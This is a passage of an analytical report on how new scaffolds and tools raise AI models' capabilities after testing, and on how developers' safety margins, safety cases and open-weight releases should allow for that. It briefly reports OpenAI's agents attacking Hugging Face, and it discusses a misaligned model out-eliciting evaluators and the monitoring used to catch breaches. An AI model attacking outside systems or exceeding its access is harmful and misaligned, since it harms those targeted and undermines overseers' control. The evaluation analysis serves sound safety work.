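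How much a better scaffold can add depends a lot on the scaffold used in the original test. *HarnessOpt-Bench (2026)* asked AI models to improve scaffolds and measured the results on other tasks. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the average gain on the paper's normalised scale was 0.309 when starting from an empty stub that scored zero, 0.132 from a basic command-line loop and 0.019 from OpenCode, a finished coding agent. *Harness Engineering (2026)* suggests a similar pattern, with success levelling off as scaffolds become more complex, but only as a guiding intuition.

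An evaluator who tested a model in a good scaffold should therefore expect fairly small gains from more work on the scaffold. But a bigger token budget can add a great deal even with the same scaffold, as the UK AISI's hacking tests showed. Large gains could also come from using models to write scaffolds, since they are getting better at it. In all six model series that *HarnessOpt-Bench* followed over eight months, the last release improved scaffolds more than the first did. Next year's models may be able to write better scaffolds for this year's models than any person has.

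*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint (2026)* proposes an experiment that would separate more work of the same kind from new tools. It would keep the model and tasks fixed and climb four rungs:

- no tools
- running tests
- searching for code as well
- writing new tools during a run and keeping them.

The paper predicts that results from repeated attempts will plateau on any of the first three rungs, and that moving up a rung will raise the plateau. Only on the fourth rung, it predicts, can the plateau rise within a single run. If this is right, a plateau with one set of tools can't be used to predict results with the next.

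### Smooth progress and sudden success

Even when models improve steadily, their success on a long task can rise abruptly. Suppose a task has n steps, the agent must get every one right, and it can't go back to fix a mistake. If it succeeds at each step with probability r, it completes the task with probability rⁿ. The table shows what happens if each generation of models makes half as many errors per step as the one before.

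| Generation | Errors per step | Success on 5 steps | Success on 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 59% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 5% | 77% | 8% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 88% | 28% |
| 4 | 1.25% | 94% | 53% |
| 5 | 0.625% | 97% | 73% |

Performance on the short task improves smoothly. On the long task, an evaluator who made 20 attempts with the first generation would probably see no successes, but three generations later the agent would succeed more than half the time.

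If a forecaster has only the first two scores on the long task, a straight line through them gives about 15% for the third generation and a sigmoid gives 57%, but the correct figure is 28%. The error rate per step is far easier to extrapolate, if evaluators have measured it. Real agents can often correct their mistakes, so they should do better than this on long tasks, but learning to notice errors can itself produce a jump in scores.

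A tool can have the same effect if it makes the unreliable steps reliable. It can also be useless or even harmful until a model is good enough to use it. *AgentIdeaBench (2026)* compared how well 28 models came up with scientific ideas with and without tools. Tools raised the average score by 0.34, but they lowered it by 0.18 for the weakest quarter of the models and raised it by 0.76 for the strongest. Models that scored higher without tools also tended to gain more from them (the correlation was 0.69). Measurement error can't easily explain this, because a model that scored too high by luck without tools would appear to gain less from them.

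Someone who tried these tools only on a weak model would conclude that they don't work. That conclusion might stay true for years and then become false with the next model release.

This may seem to conflict with the evidence that weak models gain most from scaffolds, but the difference probably depends on whether the model has to make the decisions. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, the scaffold gave a weak model instructions for each stage, whereas an agent with a search tool has to decide what to search for and which results to believe. Forecasters should therefore expect better models to gain less from scaffolds that make decisions for them and more from tools that take judgement to use.

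### Combinations and tools with no history

Ge and colleagues' formula adds the model's ability to the scaffold's and leaves out any interaction between them. Forecasts that treat tools the same way will miss the effects of combining them. In the earlier example of renting a server, web access and a payment account made far more possible together than separately.

A new kind of tool has no past scores, so nobody can fit a curve to how well agents run a fully automated biology laboratory if no such laboratory exists. A forecaster can use a trend from another field, but even well-measured trends have not been stable. In November 2025, the UK AISI estimated that the time horizon for hacking tasks doubled about every 8 months, which would make it 2.8 times as long after a year. By February 2026, the estimate was 4.7 months, which would make it 5.9 times as long. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos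 becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend, and that it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

### Models trained for their tools

Developers increasingly train a model with the tools they plan to sell it with, which undermines forecasts that treat the model and the scaffold as separate. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares three sizes of GPT-5.4 in a plain command-line scaffold and in OpenAI's Codex.

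| Model (Center for AI Safety) | Plain scaffold, % | Codex, % | Change in the odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 | 54.7 | × 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3 | 50.7 | × 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4 | 52.1 | × 1.8 |

Codex helped the two smaller models much more than the largest, and the smallest model in Codex did slightly better than the largest in the plain scaffold. This doesn't fit Ge and colleagues' formula, which adds the abilities of model and scaffold, so that Codex should multiply the odds by the same factor for all three models. A likely explanation is that the smaller models depend more on the tools they were trained with. Ge and colleagues warn that their formula may stop working as more models train alongside specialised scaffolds.

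The effect is hard to forecast from outside because developers seldom say which tools a model was trained to use. An evaluator with access to the developer can ask, but for an open-weight model the answer isn't enough. Anyone can later train the model to use other tools, as Lin and Xu did when they trained Qwen3-8B to use a Python interpreter, so a forecast has to allow for new training as well as new tools.

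## How should safety decisions allow for abilities that have not yet been unlocked?

A developer has to decide whether to release a model even though nobody can predict closely how much next year's tools will add to its abilities. Suppose a model scores 40% on a hacking test with the tools that customers will get, and security experts think a model that scored 60% would be dangerous. With a debugger and a network scanner, which a criminal could add today, the model would score 50%. With tools built over the next year, it might score 65%.

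Testing with the product's own tools takes the least work, but attackers aren't limited to those tools. Testing with tools a plausible attacker could add requires the developer to judge who the attackers are and how hard they would work, but it still produces a measured score. The 65% is an estimate that no test can confirm at the time of release. The developer can allow for it by setting a margin and acting while the measured score is still well below 60%.

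How much the 65% estimate matters depends on how quickly the developer could respond later. A developer that can add safeguards or withdraw the model within days can wait to see whether the score rises, but one that would need a year has to act on the estimate.

### How large should the margin be?

The 2023 review *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, by Davidson and colleagues, recommends testing a model with the best enhancements available and treating the result as a lower bound on its abilities. It also recommends a *safety buffer*, which means starting protective measures before the tested abilities reach the dangerous level. The review gives no formula for the size of the buffer, but a simple one can be derived from its measure of compute-equivalent gain.

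Let T be the dangerous score, and suppose scores rise by b points for each tenfold increase in training compute. The other quantities are:

- E, the compute-equivalent gain from equipment that attackers could add today but the test left out
- r, the factor by which new enhancements improve the same model each year, also measured in training compute
- t, the time in years until the developer could have protection in place if the next test went badly.

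By then, enhancements could be worth E × rᵗ times the model's training compute. The developer should therefore act now if the score is above

T − b · log₁₀(E · rᵗ).

The table uses a dangerous score of 60% and b = 15. Anthropic informally estimated the yearly gain from enhancements at about threefold, and the last column shows a year with a much larger gain.

| Time until protection could be in place | E = 1, r = 3 | E = 5, r = 3 | E = 5, r = 10 |
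|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 58% | 48% | 46% |
| 6 months | 56% | 46% | 42% |
| 12 months | 53% | 42% | 35% |

The model that scored 40% would need protection now only in the bottom right case. The time t has to include both the wait for the next test and the time needed to build safeguards. A developer that tests every six months and needs three months to build safeguards should set t to nine months.

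With r = 3, cutting t from six months to three raises the permitted score by less than 2 points, while halving E by giving the model better equipment in the test raises it by 4.5 points. So in this example, a developer with limited staff would do better to improve its elicitation than to test twice as often. Anthropic made a similar choice when it extended its testing interval from three months to six. Anthropic (2026) reports that one earlier round finished three days late because the teams were still refining their elicitation. Some of the earlier tests had also lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step.

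A margin equal to the *expected* gain will be too small about half the time. In the middle case, with E = 5 and six months, the expected gain is 14 points. If the real gain varies around that with a standard deviation of 6 points, a developer that wants only a 5% chance of the gain exceeding its margin needs a margin of about 24 points, and has to act at 36%.

The formula, like the compute-equivalent gain, doesn't work for tools that a task requires, such as a robot arm. A developer has to consider such tools one at a time, using a simulation or a human helper.

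Another way to build in a margin is to lower the success rate at which a model counts as over the safety threshold. Davidson and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2023 rule, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and treated the model as over the threshold if it passed half the tasks. This leaves hardly any margin against an attacker who can reset the target and try 22 times, because at a 10% success rate that gives a 90% chance of at least one success.

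### What developers and the EU have committed to

Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a fixed sixfold buffer, meaning that a model judged safe should stay safe through about six times more scaling, and for spending 1% of compute on elicitation. According to the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company dropped both numbers in October 2024 because new research could make such specific methods outdated, and because the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. Anthropic also acknowledges that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer.

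In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed a model to keep its existing safeguards only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds for stronger safeguards. The July 2026 version replaces this test with regular reports in which Anthropic makes its case on each risk.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is more specific about testing. Google DeepMind also has a framework, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to show they comply with the AI Act.

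| Document | Equipment in tests | Margin | When to reassess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No set method | No number | Every 3–6 months, and sooner for significantly more capable models |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Highest settings, almost no refusals, best available scaffolds; fine-tuning if OpenAI will release the weights | No number, but each result counts as a lower bound | After a significant change in deployment, such as major new features |
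| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Scaffolds and other additions like those users will probably build | An alert threshold, meant to be reached before the dangerous level | Regularly, and more often if progress makes the margin too small |
| EU code, July 2025 | State-of-the-art elicitation that matches realistic misusers and the expected use | Required, but the developer chooses the size | After material changes, such as new tools; at least every six months for a developer's most capable models on the market |

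None of them sets the size of the margin, so a developer that expects small gains can choose a small one. The EU code comes closest to the reasoning behind the formula, because under it developers should allow for improvements after the assessment and for elicitation that fell short. It also lists affordances, such as access to tools, computing power and physical systems, as a source of risk separate from capabilities.

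The documents differ most on what happens when an old model gets a new tool. OpenAI and the EU code both treat a significant change of this kind as a reason to reassess the model. Anthropic's conditions for an extra report concern more capable or riskier models, so Anthropic might not report the effect of a new tool on an existing model until its next regular report, which could be up to six months away.

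OpenAI also considers tools when it defines levels of danger. A model reaches the "Critical" level in biology if somebody *can* connect it to equipment that makes a biological threat without human intervention. A "tool-augmented model" can reach the same level in hacking by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. OpenAI therefore can't classify a model as safe just because its own product lacks the equipment.

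OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) said the company could not rule out that its coming model Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached that level, given "the right tools and access". The company had added safeguards in the 25 days between the two announcements. Acting on a doubt in this way serves part of the purpose of a numerical margin.

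Official guidance is stronger on how to test models than on how much to allow for abilities unlocked later. For example, the International Network's advice on tuning scaffolds and the UK AISI's protocol for elicitation experiments both help an evaluator reduce E, but neither covers what a developer should assume about r.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company policies as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May to show how its practices fit the Californian law and the EU code. SB 53 requires a new report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model, but large developers set their own criteria for what counts. Connecting a model to a browser might therefore require a new report or might not, depending on the developer's criteria.

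Davidson and colleagues point out that a regulator whose rules apply only to large training runs would miss cheap enhancements made afterwards.

### An audit for every new affordance

In its 2023 framework, Apollo Research proposed that auditors reassess a system whenever somebody plans to expand its affordances, such as its tools and access. A single test before release covers only the access the system has at the time, so under Apollo's approach each later expansion is a separate decision with its own evidence.

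Suppose a company releases a chatbot in January and, without changing the model, connects it to a browser in March, lets it spend customers' money in June and publishes its weights in September. If the company tests the model only once, before release, it has evidence only about the chatbot. Under Apollo's proposal it would need four assessments, and the June assessment would have to cover browsing and spending together, since the combination may allow far more than either alone.

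The proposal works best for tools and access that the developer controls. Customers can connect a hosted model to their own software without telling anyone, and no auditor could inspect every connection. A practical version would audit types of access, such as running code or sending payments, and test each type with the strongest tools customers are likely to build.

A better model can do more with the same access, as AISI found in July 2026. A safety assessment should therefore cover a particular model with particular access, and expire when either changes.

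OpenAI adopted something similar for its own research after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused research-cluster work in which frontier models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, then reviewed each workload before letting it resume. It also began to monitor every use of Astra with tools, where it had previously concentrated on the uses it thought riskiest. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

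This monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it covers. That is a lot, but the monitoring doesn't depend on anyone having predicted what Astra would do with a given tool. Similarly, Davidson and colleagues argue that a developer needs a smaller safety buffer for a released model if it watches how customers use the model and can cut off a dangerous enhancement. In the formula, monitoring shortens t.

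### Arguing that a model is unable to do harm

A developer can defend a release by presenting a *safety case*, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. An *inability argument* is a safety case based on the claim that the system can't do the harmful thing. In 2024, the UK AISI published a template for an inability argument about hacking. The developer lists the ways a model could lead to serious attacks and chooses test tasks that stand in for each. It then describes the test conditions and shows that the model's results were poor enough to support the claim.

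A new tool can break this argument in several places.

| Premise | How a new tool could break it |
|---|---|
| The developer has considered every important way to cause harm | Shared storage lets agents pool their work, and nobody had considered an attack by hundreds of agents |
| A model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the real attack | Ready-made attack software does the step that the test task measured |
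| The tests gave the model what an attacker could give it | Somebody publishes a better scaffold |

In all three cases, the model's test results remain accurate but no longer show that it lacks the ability. In 2025, someone arguing that Claude Sonnet 4 lacked an ability could have cited its failure on nearly all of Singer and colleagues' simulated networks, until their Incalmo software reversed that result.

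The second premise is easy to get wrong. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain that success at the test task has to be *necessary* for the real attack. Suppose a model is tested on writing an exploit for a software flaw. Failure is reassuring only if an attacker would have to write one. If the attacker can buy an exploit or steal a password instead, a model that fails the test might still carry out the rest of the attack.

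The template is most useful for showing which part of the argument a new tool affects. If someone releases a better scaffold, the developer can rerun the same tasks with it, but a tool that opens a new route to harm requires different tasks.

Arguments that a model lacks an ability are easy to confuse with arguments that it lacks access. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists several claims a developer might make to show that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm. One, about ability, is that the model can't act autonomously. Another, about access, is that the system's design and permissions leave it no channel through which to act. The claim about access can suddenly fail if somebody grants a permission, misconfigures a network or underestimates what an agent can reach, all of which happened in 2026.

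Developers can no longer argue that their strongest models are safe because they lack the ability to hack. OpenAI rates Astra as Critical, so its case for releasing the model has to rest on safeguards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company regards full safety cases as a goal to work towards, because new abilities emerge at each level and make it hard to argue for safety to the standard used in aviation or nuclear power.

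### What tests can't rule out

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that current methods cannot establish an upper bound on what a model can do, because a failure may only mean the evaluators didn't find the right prompt, tool or training. One of their examples is the jump in buffer-overflow scores with Naptime. GPT-4 Turbo achieved most of that jump in a single attempt.

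Abilities that have not yet been unlocked add a problem that better tools can't solve. A model may have most of the skills a dangerous task requires and pick up the rest from material it reads while working. Evaluators who test each skill separately will then find that the model lacks skills it could learn by itself.

They also criticise safety buffers. A buffer works only if warning signs appear well before the dangerous ability does and the next test falls between the two. If the gap is shorter than expected, the model can pass from safe to dangerous between tests. Warning signs and danger may also arrive together, for example when one new scaffold produces both, and then more frequent tests don't help.

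The formula for the margin has the same weakness, because it assumes scores rise smoothly, but success on a long attack can rise abruptly.

Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could in principle bound the risk of misuse, provided the evaluators are better at eliciting abilities than the attackers are, which is close to Redwood Research's position. They think evaluators are not good enough at this in practice, and that a developer whose argument depends on its evaluators having special access, such as fine-tuning, must also be able to stop others from stealing the model. They are more pessimistic about bounding the risk from a misaligned model that acts for itself, because it might use its abilities better than any evaluator can, even one who outdoes human attackers.

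*Declare and Justify* proposes requiring developers to publish the assumptions behind their tests, justify each one and let outside experts review the justifications. For an existing model, the developer would have to defend its list of threats, its choice of test tasks and how well it elicited the model's abilities. Predictions about future models need further assumptions, including that warning signs will appear before the danger does, that the developer is tracking everything that improves its models, and that its forecasts are accurate.

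Declaring assumptions takes little effort and would make a developer's decisions much easier to check. For instance, a company would have to write, "we assume that no scaffold published in the next six months will more than double this model's success rate." Outsiders could then compare the assumption with the gains from past scaffolds and see when it had failed.

Barnett and Thiergart go further and want regulators to stop AI development where the assumptions are unjustified. They believe that no one can currently justify several of them. Applying this rule to frontier models today would halt development for an unknown length of time, until researchers find methods that don't yet exist. Whether to reject the rule or accept the halt depends on how likely, and how bad, one thinks the unseen abilities are.

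### The cost of assuming the worst

Worst-case assumptions can also lead to unnecessary restrictions. In the earlier example, a developer that wanted only a 5% chance of a model reaching the dangerous level before it could respond had to act at a score of 36%, so it would restrict the model that scored 40%. On the same assumptions, that model has only about a 16% chance of reaching the dangerous level before the developer could respond, so the restriction would be unnecessary about five times out of six.

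Combining several worst-case assumptions may also make a decision far more cautious than the developer intended. Suppose a developer assumes the worst about the attacker's skill, the attacker's budget and the next scaffold, and each assumption has a 5% chance of being true. If they are independent, the chance that all three hold is one in 8,000.

High test scores can also overstate danger. Models outscored biologists on ABC-Bench, but mid-2025 models gave beginners little measurable help in Active Site's laboratory trial. Anthropic's 2023 policy required stronger safeguards for models that could survive and copy themselves, but the company later concluded that this ability, at the level it had specified, didn't call for them, and it revised the threshold. Barnett and Thiergart note that skilled attackers may find it easier to do the work directly than to extract it from a model that isn't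 much better than people.

Delays can also hold back safety work. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Many Astra workloads were still paused in mid-August. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new, more secure systems first, which suggests the pause had interrupted some of it. Delays also hold back useful products, including tools that find security flaws so that companies can fix them.

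Anthropic has given up its earlier promise to meet a fixed standard of safety regardless of what other developers do. Its main argument is that if careful developers paused while the rest continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The argument has some force, but any developer can use it, and a company that profits from releasing models has a reason to find it convincing. It is also an argument for rules that bind all developers, which Anthropic says it supports.

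A safety margin can be justified even if it causes many false alarms. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Suppose restricting a model costs $500 million in lost benefits, and severe harm would cost $200 billion. If the model has a 16% chance of becoming dangerous, a dangerous model has a 5% chance of leading to severe harm, and the restriction would prevent half of that harm, then the restriction saves an average of 0.16 × 0.05 × 0.5 × $200 billion, or $800 million. It is worth the cost, even though it will probably prove unnecessary. But if any one of those three estimates were half as large, the average saving would fall to $400 million, less than the restriction costs.

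No developer knows these probabilities to within a factor of two, so the calculation can't settle a real case. But it shows that the burden of a restriction matters as much as the risk. A remote possibility can justify a measure that imposes little burden, such as monitoring the few customers who connect a model to laboratory equipment. Stopping a release for everyone needs a stronger case.

### Weights that nobody can recall

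Most of these calculations assume that the developer can still act after the release. Once a model's weights have been published or stolen, the developer cannot withdraw the copies when somebody invents a new tool. NIST's 2024 draft guidance on the misuse of foundation models warns that developers have few ways to reverse the release of a model's weights.

In the formula, t is then the time for which people will go on using the model, rather than the time until the next test. With E = 5 and r = 3, a model that people use for five years would need a margin of about 46 points. The developer could release the weights only if the model scored below 14%, compared with 46% for a hosted model that the developer could protect within six months. Threefold gains probably won't continue for five years on one old model, since the easiest improvements come early. Even with half that margin, the limit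 would be 37%.

Publishing the weights also raises E, because anyone can fine-tune the model or remove its refusals. OpenAI's framework therefore calls for fine-tuning in tests of models whose weights the company will release. But Barnett and Thiergart point out that once the weights are public, attackers can do nearly everything evaluators can, and they have much longer to do it.

A developer can reduce uncertainty about a model's future abilities by hosting it for a year before publishing its weights. During that year, the developer can retest the model with each new scaffold and measure how much its abilities grow. If the gains are small and slowing, the developer has a stronger case for release than any forecast at launch could have provided. If a new tool makes the model dangerous, the developer can still restrict access to the model.
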